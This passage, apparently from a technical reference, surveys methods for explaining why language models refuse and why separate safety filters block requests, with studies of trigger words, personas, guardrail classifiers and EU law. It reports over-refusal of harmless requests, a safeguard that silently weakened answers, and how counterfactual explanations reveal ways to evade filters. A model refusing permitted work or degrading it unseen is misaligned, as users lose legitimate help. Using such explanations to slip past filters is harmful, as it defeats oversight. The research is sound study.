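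Alternatively, the true rate may never have been 6%. The researchers chose this prompt from 1,000 because it scored high on at least one of the two models, and some prompts score high by luck. If the true rate was 3%, each word would have about a 5% chance of scoring 0 and a 19% chance of scoring 0 or 1. Five such scores among 17 words would not be surprising.

Llama continued another prompt, "That it's led by a 'band of merry Trump-", with toxic text in 27 of 100 runs. Masking either "a" or "of" alone reduced this to 0. A drop this large is practically impossible by chance, but it is implausible that the word "of" made the model toxic. Masking itself, or the broken phrase it leaves behind, is a much more likely cause.

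A few controls would separate these possibilities. Running the original prompt several more times would give a better estimate of its true rate and show how often it falls below the threshold without any edit. Retesting each explanation on fresh samples would correct for the algorithm's selection of the lowest scores, which are often low partly by chance. Masking random words, or inserting a blank without removing anything, would measure the effect of masking itself. If these edits lower the rate as much as masking "call" does, the word "call" doesn't explain the drop.

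Detecting a change in rare behavior takes many runs. For example, detecting a drop from 6% to 2% four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 380 runs of each version of the prompt. Changes in refusals are often easier to detect, because a model tends to refuse a given request nearly always or hardly ever. A drop from 80% to 20% takes only about ten runs of each version to detect. Testing many words still requires fresh samples at the end.

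### CELL

An alternative to masking is to write a new prompt. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, look for the most similar prompt that gets a sufficiently different response:

$$\min_{x}\ f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0,\ \text{LLM}(x_0),\ \text{LLM}(x)\big) \geq \delta.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original prompt, and $f$ counts the edits needed to turn $x_0$ into $x$. The function $g$ compares the new response with the original one, and $\delta$ is the difference required. One version of $g$ estimates how likely the new response is to contradict the original. Another measures how much less helpful the new response is. For refusals, $g$ could use the output of a refusal classifier.

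The method splits the prompt into pieces of one or more words, masks some of them and has the language model T5 fill the gaps. A simple version, m-CELL, replaces every piece in turn, keeps the best edit and repeats. This takes too many calls to be practical for long prompts, so CELL has a fixed limit on calls. It tries edits of both the original prompt and earlier edits, keeps the most promising, and tries more edits of each. On long documents, its number of calls levels off.

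Luss and colleagues give an example that is close to a refusal. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B about the worst part of its job, it did not give an informative answer, but it did when CELL changed "worst" to "most important". They attribute the difference to the model's safety training. Infilling changed the question being asked, a limitation that also applies to refusals. The explanation is valid, but it does not show whether the model reacted to the word "worst" or to the idea of complaining about its work.

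The next table shows how often CELL found a contradictory response to 500 prompts about moral questions, and how much of the prompt it changed:

| Words per piece | Found, Llama 8B | Found, Llama 70B | Prompt changed, Llama 8B | Prompt changed, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 66% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 71% | 79% | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 78% | 32% | 32% |

Luss and colleagues compared CELL with asking Llama 8B to edit the prompt so that the response would contradict the original. Llama's edits produced contradictions 12% to 15% of the time, depending on the temperature, while CELL's did so 75% to 85% of the time. A classifier that detects contradictions judged the results, which gives CELL an advantage because it uses such a classifier in its search. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at predicting what will change their own answers.

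CELL gets only one response to each prompt it tries, so a search that stops at the first contradiction will sometimes stop at a prompt that got an unusual response by chance. This may partly explain why CELL's success rate rose with temperature while the other method's barely changed. An easy way to check would be to run the original and final prompts ten times each.

### Words that trigger refusals

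Researchers have studied the causes of over-refusal mostly with sets of test prompts. An early set, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Such contrasts work like handmade counterfactuals. Yuan and colleagues' later set includes the question of how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and an unsafe version replaces the lights with a person. A model that refuses only the unsafe version has taken the target into account, while one that refuses both is probably reacting to the verb.

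Yuan and colleagues also marked the words in each prompt that they expected to cause refusals, and checked whether attribution methods picked out the same words for Llama 3.1 8B. SHAP matched the marked words 82% of the time. Masking one token at a time matched them only 71% of the time, perhaps because it misses words that can substitute for each other. This is the closest existing test of word-level explanations for refusals, but it measures agreement with what people expected, not whether changing those words would have changed the response.

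In a further experiment, a language model rephrased the safe prompts to avoid the words SHAP had flagged. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 98.7% of them, up from 91.6%. Telling Llama to ignore the flagged words raised the figure to only 93.0%. So wording caused many of the refusals, although rephrasing changes more than the flagged words, and the experiment did not include random rephrasing for comparison.

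Some trigger words are common to several models. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) found that Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak", and that words related to theft or insults ranked high across model families. Llama models reacted to a wider variety of words.

#### Where triggers come from

Safety training usually shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model then associates refusal with everything in those requests, including harmless parts such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". The paper calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

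To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest. One result was a request about how to retrieve documents legally from an office filing cabinet. GPT-4o then reworded each request three times, moving further from the original each time, until the filing cabinet had disappeared and only a general question about obtaining office documents was left. These are the refusal rates of a Llama 3 model whose earlier safety training someone had removed, before and after Xue and colleagues trained it to refuse:

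| Version of the request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Reworded more freely | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Reduced to a general question | 2.0% | 45.4% |

All these requests are harmless, so the high refusal rates after training reflect over-refusal. The rates fell as the wording moved away from the training data, which supports the idea of triggers. But a small change in wording made almost no difference, so the model was not reacting only to exact words. The model still refused the most general version nearly half the time.

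The training can spread refusals even further. After one version of it, the same model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which contain no risky words, so a list of trigger words could hardly explain the refusals. Xue and colleagues reduced the rate to 1% by including 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, each with a helpful answer. Including about 22,000 ordinary requests had not prevented the problem. However, protection became weaker, and the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

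Kim and Kim studied the refusals in the training data instead of the requests. A typical refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by a reason. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on refusals with both parts and another on the reasons alone. The first copy answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and the second answered 71%, while both answered only a few percent of the harmful ones. The first copy refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Training on reasons that all began with "Thank you for asking!" lowered the figure from 71% to 44%, so a repeated opening makes the model answer fewer safe prompts even if it does not express a refusal.

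They then showed directly that training can turn a particular word into a trigger. They picked five words and trained five models, each with the stock statement in refusals of requests that contained one of the words, and with reasons alone in all other refusals. The table gives the share of 50 harmless prompts per word that the models answered:

| Word in the prompt | No stock statements | Stock statement with this word | Stock statement with another word (average) |
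|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 89% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because those models were also given stock statements, but not with this word. The differences are between 6 and 17 percentage points, or 3 to 8 prompts out of 50. Each difference is weak evidence, but all five are in the same direction. For "money", most of the drop from 60% occurred whichever word came with the stock statement, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to "money".

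### Personas and paraphrases

Other parts of a prompt can affect refusals as much as risky words do. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models how a particular kind of person would classify a text. They used 15 descriptions of the person, such as "a Muslim person" or "an able-bodied person", along with nine phrasings and three tasks. The models refused 14.7% of the time when judging how offensive a text was, 5.6% when judging politeness, and 1.4% when judging whether one sentence followed from another.

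On the two more sensitive tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for "a Black person" and 12.3% for "a White person", but 4.2% for "an able-bodied person". Changing only the description in the prompt is a proper counterfactual test. A user who saw only that the model had refused to rate a text for offensiveness would probably blame the text rather than the description.

Paraphrases had the smallest effect on average, but a large effect in some models. Llama 3 8B refused 23% of all the offensiveness prompts, but 55% of those that allowed a free-form answer. Prompts that required only a label were refused far less often.

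The choice of model affected refusals most. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts and Qwen2.5 32B refused none. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models. An explanation based on editing the prompt cannot reveal this effect because it holds the model fixed. It can identify the phrase that would have avoided a refusal, but it cannot show that most other models would have answered the original prompt.

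### One word or the whole request

Suppose a chatbot refuses to print the lyrics of a current hit song, but responds normally when someone masks the word "lyrics". One explanation is that the model reacts to the word. Another is that it has worked out that the request involves copyrighted text, and that masking "lyrics" hides what the user is asking for. The counterfactual is equally valid in both cases. Other edits can tell them apart:

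| Request | Model that reacts to the word "lyrics" | Model that judges the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| Print the lyrics of this year's biggest hit | refuses | refuses |
| Print the ____ of this year's biggest hit | answers | answers |
| Print every word the singer sings in this year's biggest hit | answers | refuses |
| Print the lyrics of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" | refuses | answers |

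A word itself causes a refusal if replacing it with a synonym removes the refusal and the word also triggers refusals of unrelated harmless requests. If the refusal persists after rewording but disappears when the request is made clearly acceptable, the word only reflects a judgment about the whole request. Masking and deletion cannot distinguish these cases because they remove part of the request's meaning along with the word. The balloon question is easy to test because "inflate" means the same as "blow up" here. If the model answers when the question uses "inflate" but also refuses to blow up a photo to poster size, the phrase "blow up" caused the original refusal.

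A model's response can depend on isolated risky words or on meaningful parts of the request. Two of the models Kim and Kim trained differed only in the form of the refusals in their training data. One was trained with stock statements, and in about 61% of the harmless XSTest prompts they inspected, the words that most affected the start of its response were isolated risky words. The other was trained on reasons alone, and the most influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 99% of cases. A word-level explanation can therefore be right for one model and wrong for another that refuses the same request, depending on how each was trained.

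Refusals of requests that really are harmful seem to depend more on meaning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to change the reason a model gave for refusing by rewriting the prompts. When the rewritten prompts asked for something beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting the prompts as vague requests made no measurable difference. The paper suggests this may be because a model that recognizes a harmful request keeps refusing on safety grounds however the request is phrased.

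Changing the context may also have little effect. *Introspective Coupling* describes an attempt to train a model to predict which descriptions of the user would change whether it refused. One description said that the user worked for a children's homework program. Descriptions like this almost never turned an answer into a refusal, so the model had too few examples of that change to learn from and never predicted it.

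A word can also be a partial cause. Goethals and colleagues' synonyms lowered the rate of right-leaning articles without eliminating them, and Xue and colleagues' rewordings did the same for refusals. In such cases, a rate is more accurate than a yes-or-no explanation. For example, a user who read "The model refuses this question 80% of the time with 'blow up' and 30% of the time with 'inflate'" would learn that the phrase affects refusals but isn't the only cause.

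## Explaining the decisions of separate safety filters

Sometimes a separate program reads a request to a chatbot first and blocks it, even though the main model would have answered. This program is a classifier with a score and a threshold, so it is much more like the web-page filter that Martens and Provost explained than the main model's own refusal is.

### How a filter decides

Artificial Analysis' comparison *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) describes a safety filter, or "guardrail model", as a classifier whose only job is to decide whether a text is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Some products filter only the user's prompt, some only the response, and some both. A response filter can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent.

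Some filters are small transformers that output a score. Others are language models that read the text along with a list of harm categories, then write "safe" or "unsafe" and name the categories that apply. One list from NVIDIA has 23 categories, including violence, malware and unauthorized advice. A few newer filters have no fixed list, so the operator writes a policy in ordinary language and supplies it with every text. For a filter that writes its verdict, the score here is the probability it gives to the word "unsafe".

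Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis suggests that a medical product should accept more false alarms than a social platform, because a single miss can do more harm.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. If one flags a request on a topic such as offensive hacking or biology, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series can answer instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose to launch with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid delaying the release for weeks or months. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to the weaker model.

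Anthropic trained the biology classifier on data based on a written set of rules. In August, it rewrote the rules to allow many more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design also still went to Opus, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

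According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Developers who use the model through its programming interface get slightly more information. In an example from *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a blocked request returns the category "cyber" and a sentence about restrictions on that kind of content, but nothing that identifies the words that set off the filter.

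### One filter is easy to test, several are not

A filter avoids two of the problems that make refusals hard to explain. It returns a verdict, so nobody has to judge whether a long, evasive answer counts as a refusal. It also normally gives the same text the same score every time, so testing a text once can replace dozens of runs. If the filter generates its verdict as text, the verdict could vary between runs, but a temperature of 0 prevents most of this. A developer who sees the score can also tell when an edit has nearly changed the verdict.

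Someone outside the company usually sees only the final result, which may depend on several filters. Suppose a lab worker writes, "The server crashed and our cell cultures died. What do I tell the insurer?" Two oversensitive filters, each with a threshold of 0.5, score the message as follows:

| Words deleted | Hacking filter | Biology filter | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.7 | blocked |
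| crashed | 0.3 | 0.7 | blocked |
| cultures | 0.8 | 0.2 | blocked |
| crashed, cultures | 0.3 | 0.2 | answered |

The user sees no change after deleting either word alone, so for them the smallest explanation of the block is both words together. A developer who can see both scores has a one-word explanation for each filter. This is another case of redundancy, and it would occur even if both scores were additive, because the system blocks the message when *either* score reaches its threshold. If the filters run in order and stop at the first one that fires, the user may not learn about the second filter until the first no longer fires.

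Fable 5's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed may trigger a block. In that case, no edit to the user's message would lift it. The flagged text also stays in the conversation and can trigger the filter again, so edits need to be tested in a new conversation, as self-generated counterfactuals do.

Opus has its own safety systems, which may block the request again. Developers receive the same status, "refusal", whether a filter blocks the request or the model itself refuses. Bricken and colleagues explain that developers can learn from the category which filter was responsible, but the category field can be empty. If a filter checks responses, its decision also depends on what the model writes in that run, so the tester must again estimate a rate from many runs.

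### A filter that labels its own evidence

Most filters do not identify the words that led to a decision, so a word-level explanation requires a search afterwards. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a filter that produces the decision and the explanation together. A transformer turns the prompt into one embedding per token. One output layer classifies the whole prompt as safe or unsafe from a weighted average of these embeddings. A second layer labels each token as safe or unsafe from its own embedding, and the tokens it labels unsafe are the explanation.

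To train the second layer, Islam and Surdeanu needed examples with labeled words. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt: why is it considered safe, and why is it considered unsafe? They used the answers only if both gave the correct verdict, and kept only the words the model named in both. This gave them word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the data set.

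They trained both layers together by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}}{2\sigma_2^2} + \log \sigma_1 + \log \sigma_2.$$

The first two terms measure the error on each task. The network also learns $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, which determine how much each task counts. The logarithms stop the network from shrinking the loss by making both very large.

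The table shows F1 scores for the largest version of LEG, trained and tested on the same data set in each case. F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a classifier flags with the share of flagged items that are unsafe. A perfect score is 100.

| Data set | LEG's verdicts | LEG's word labels | SHAP's word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 45.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.7 | 75.8 | 39.9 |
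| ToxicChat | 78.6 | 66.0 | 21.5 |

With 304 million parameters, LEG roughly matches filters more than 20 times its size on the first two data sets. The comparison with SHAP is less impressive than it looks, because the correct answers for the word labels came from the same GPT-4o-mini procedure as LEG's training labels. LEG was therefore trained to predict the labels GPT-4o-mini would give, while SHAP estimates which words changed the classifier's score. If an odd word that no reader would blame affected a filter's score, SHAP would lose points for reporting it. LEG scored between 50 and 66 against one person's labels for 50 prompts from each data set.

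The layer that gives the verdict does not take the word labels as input. It uses the same embeddings as the layer that labels the words, so the two probably respond to similar things, but this does not guarantee that the labeled words are the ones that produced the verdict.

### Does removing the labeled words flip the verdict?

Islam and Surdeanu tested this by masking the one, two or three words that LEG had most confidently labeled unsafe and running the filter again. The filter's F1 score fell every time, and they conclude that the explanations are faithful. They don't report how many verdicts flipped, only the overall scores, but that number can be estimated.

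Suppose there are $N$ unsafe prompts, and the filter catches $T$ of them and raises $A$ false alarms. With F1 written as a fraction $F$,

$$F = \frac{2T}{T + A + N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{F}{2-F}\,(A+N).$$

If masking leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, then $T$ is proportional to $F/(2-F)$. Comparing this value before and after masking gives the share of caught prompts that the filter no longer flags. These are the results for the medium-sized version of LEG, where the last column is this reference's own estimate:

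| Data set | F1, full prompt | F1, three words masked | Estimated share of verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.5 | 40.4 | 67% |
| WildGuardMix | 87.1 | 77.0 | 19% |
| ToxicChat | 67.4 | 37.1 | 55% |

The true shares are higher if masking also removed false alarms, but for WildGuardMix the same formula gives at most 37% even if masking removed all of them. So removing the top labeled words usually changes the verdict on AEGIS2.0 but usually not on WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix labels may be good evidence that a prompt is unsafe, but they are mostly not counterfactual explanations.

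Islam and Surdeanu did not mask random words for comparison. Masking any word can change a model's behavior, as the tests on toxic continuations showed, so some of the flips may have little to do with the labels.

Checking each explanation before showing it would take little time. The medium-sized LEG takes about 8 milliseconds per prompt on a data-center chip. If it labels five words, the system can mask all five and see whether the flag disappears. If it does, one pass of pruning can remove unnecessary words from the explanation, and the whole check takes six runs, or about 50 milliseconds. If the flag remains, the system can still show the labels, but it should not suggest that the prompt would have passed without those words.

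### Reasons rebuilt after the verdict

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) followed LEG in October with LR-Guard, a filter built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They started from an earlier filter that writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and then compares the two. They trained LR-Guard to imitate this process without writing it down. LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens to the prompt and uses their internal states in place of the written reasoning. It then outputs a verdict and the exact phrases that count as evidence. A second component can turn the internal states back into readable text on request.

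LR-Guard's verdicts are slightly better than LEG's on AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, with F1 scores of 88.0 and 88.9, and clearly better on ToxicChat, with 83.7. Its evidence phrases are about as accurate as LEG's labels. It takes about half a second to produce a verdict and its evidence phrases, which is about 19 times faster than the filter it learned from but far slower than LEG.

The rebuilt reasoning is easier to read than a list of words, but it is weaker evidence about the decision because LR-Guard produces it after the verdict and was trained to make it resemble the earlier filter's reasoning. One person checked 100 examples and found that the reasoning's conclusion agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85. In the other 15, a user asking for an explanation would have received reasoning that didn't support the verdict.

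Islam and colleagues tested whether the internal states matter by replacing the states for one prompt with those from another. Confidence in the correct verdict generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label. This is good evidence that the states influence the verdict. They did not test whether removing the evidence phrases changes the verdict.

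*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, August 2026) goes further in describing what the highlighted words mean. Its data set contains 6,011 prompts with labeled phrases, and the labels distinguish harmful acts from their targets. In "steal from a church", for instance, the whole phrase is labeled as a crime and "church" as its target. A separate "harmless" label marks phrases that only look dangerous, such as "kill the lights". The best language model trained on this data scored 0.84 out of 1 for finding the phrases and 0.77 for also choosing the right label.

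Two of Piano and colleagues' smaller models only find phrases, so the team added a rule that flags a prompt if it contains at least one phrase with a harmful label. For these models, the highlighted phrases alone determine the verdict. Deleting them from the prompt might still not remove the flag, because the model would process the shorter prompt from scratch and could highlight something else.

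### The trigger, the rule and the mistake

When a filter blocks a request, the user may want to know which words affected the score, which rule the filter applied, or whether it applied the rule correctly. A counterfactual about the prompt shows only which words affected the score.

Suppose a student asks Fable 5, "What do mitochondria do?", and the filter sends the question to Opus. Replacing "mitochondria" with "carburetors" would have avoided the switch. That is a valid counterfactual, and it would be equally valid in June or September 2026, but the rest of the explanation would differ:

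| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Word that moved the score | mitochondria | mitochondria |
| Rule | block nearly all biology | block dangerous and dual-use biology |
| Was the rule correctly applied? | yes | no, unless the safety margin covers it |

In June the student's complaint would have been about the rule, which Anthropic had deliberately made too broad. In September it would have been about either the classifier or the width of the safety margin. Knowing that "mitochondria" was the trigger doesn't help decide between them.

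It can be hard to say which rule a filter applied. Anthropic's biology classifier learned from examples that reflect the written rules, so it can classify a request without looking up any particular rule. The category that a filter reports is another prediction, and it can be wrong even when the filter was right to block the request. When the models in Piano and colleagues' tests mislabeled offensive language, they labeled it a hateful or discriminatory act about 45% of the time.

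With filters that take a written policy, the operator can run a more direct test by editing the policy instead of the prompt. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for one such filter lists nine kinds of harm. For a flagged prompt, the operator could delete each of the nine in turn and see whether the flag disappears. If it disappears only when the rule on malware is deleted, that rule was needed for the decision. Deleting one of two overlapping rules might not remove the flag, just as deleting one of two redundant words might not, so the operator might also have to delete rules in pairs.

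No number of edits to a request can settle whether the filter applied the rule correctly, because that depends on what the request means and what the rule is for. Mistakes are also more common among blocked requests than a filter's error rate suggests. ToxicChat consists of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them unsafe. One version of LR-Guard, trained on other data, wrongly flagged only 5.3% of the harmless prompts, but because most prompts were harmless, these mistakes made up 43% of everything it flagged.

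The errors also depend heavily on training data. The largest LEG wrongly flagged 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on WildGuardMix and 22% after training on AEGIS2.0. A user given a word-level explanation for one of these wrong flags would not learn that the same network, trained on different examples, might have allowed the prompt.

### Who should see the explanation

The smallest change that would lift a filter's block is useful advice for a user whose request was harmless, but it also shows a user with a harmful request how to evade the filter. The system cannot simply give explanations only to users with harmless requests, because it blocked those requests after failing to distinguish them from harmful ones.

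One response is to keep the filter secret, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The model launched with an additional safeguard against requests about developing frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison describes the safeguard as limiting the model's effectiveness on such requests without notifying the user. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account defended the choice by arguing that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and have very few false positives.

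That argument has some merit, but a user who doesn't know about a decision cannot question it, and may blame the poor answer on the model or on their own prompt. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologized and ended the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would show when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 and would give developers a reason.

If users can see when a filter blocks a text, withholding the trigger words makes the filter harder to evade but not impossible, because each block still shows that a particular text did not pass. Companies can make large-scale probing more expensive by charging for blocked requests. In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a filter blocked before the model had written anything. By September, it charged for such requests in biology and two other areas to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters. This also makes honest searches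 for counterfactuals more expensive.

A sensible compromise is to give different people different amounts of detail. Developers and auditors need the full explanation: the score from each filter, the trigger words, the policy and the results of any edits. They can fix the filters and look for patterns across thousands of blocks that no single user would see. The details could leak, so access needs controls. Some auditors should come from outside the company, which could otherwise pick the most flattering explanation.

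A category is usually enough for users to understand what kind of rule was involved and decide whether to object. It reveals much less than a list of words, but users cannot check it, and a label as broad as "bio" does little to explain why a homework question triggered the filter. Companies could also say whether the trigger was in the user's message, an attached file or a search result. That would spare users from rewriting a message that didn't trigger the filter, without revealing which words to change.

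Trigger words and categories cannot show whether a filter made a mistake, but a person reviewing an appeal can judge this. Human review is slow and expensive, so companies could reserve it for repeated blocks or serious consequences. Anthropic lets users report wrong blocks and says these reports help it narrow the filters, but it does not promise a decision on each case. People who do defensive security work can apply for verification to use Opus with fewer blocks, which helps established professionals more than a student with one odd question.

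### What the law requires

Three EU laws give people a right to reasons for some automated decisions, but none of them clearly covers an ordinary chatbot block.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask an organization to explain a decision it made about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not mention counterfactuals.

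A July 2026 amendment has complicated the timing. The signed text from the Council of the EU leaves Article 86 unchanged, and under the new timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the article applies from August 2, 2026. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk apply to the systems relevant here only from December 2, 2027. It is therefore unclear how much use anyone can make of the right before then.

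Even after that date, Article 86 will rarely apply to a chatbot's filter. It covers a list of uses, including recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring, but not the screening of chatbot prompts. If an employer's hiring system rejected an applicant because a filter had blocked one of their answers, the applicant could ask the employer to explain the rejection, and the filter would be part of the explanation.

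The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, requires more detail. Under Article 17, a service that stores content for users must give a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their content, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the rule involved, why the content breaks it, and how to challenge the decision. A counterfactual leaves out the rule and why the content breaks it.

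A social network that deletes a post clearly has this duty, but a company whose chatbot declines to answer a private prompt probably doesn't, because it has not removed anything the user had stored or published. The duty is more likely to apply if the company takes down a custom chatbot that a user shared on its site, or closes an account because of what the user uploaded.

The General Data Protection Regulation is the only one of these laws under which a court has discussed something like a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to an explanation in it, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that there is one. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said that the explanation must enable the person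 to understand and challenge the decision.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, handing over an algorithm isn't enough. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which the court offered as one suitable method but did not require.

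The court also faced a version of the disclosure problem, because Dun & Bradstreet wanted to protect its trade secrets. CDBF, a Swiss center for banking law, explains that a company cannot use business secrecy to withhold the information from an authority or court, which must weigh both sides' interests. A similar arrangement might suit safety filters, in which an independent body examines details that would be risky to give to every user.

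This right also depends on the decision's effect on the person. It covers fully automated decisions that use personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. A user whose biology question goes to Opus instead of Fable 5 loses very little, and the filter reacted to the question rather than to facts about the user. Someone would have a much stronger case if an automated system misread their messages and they permanently lost an account they need for work.
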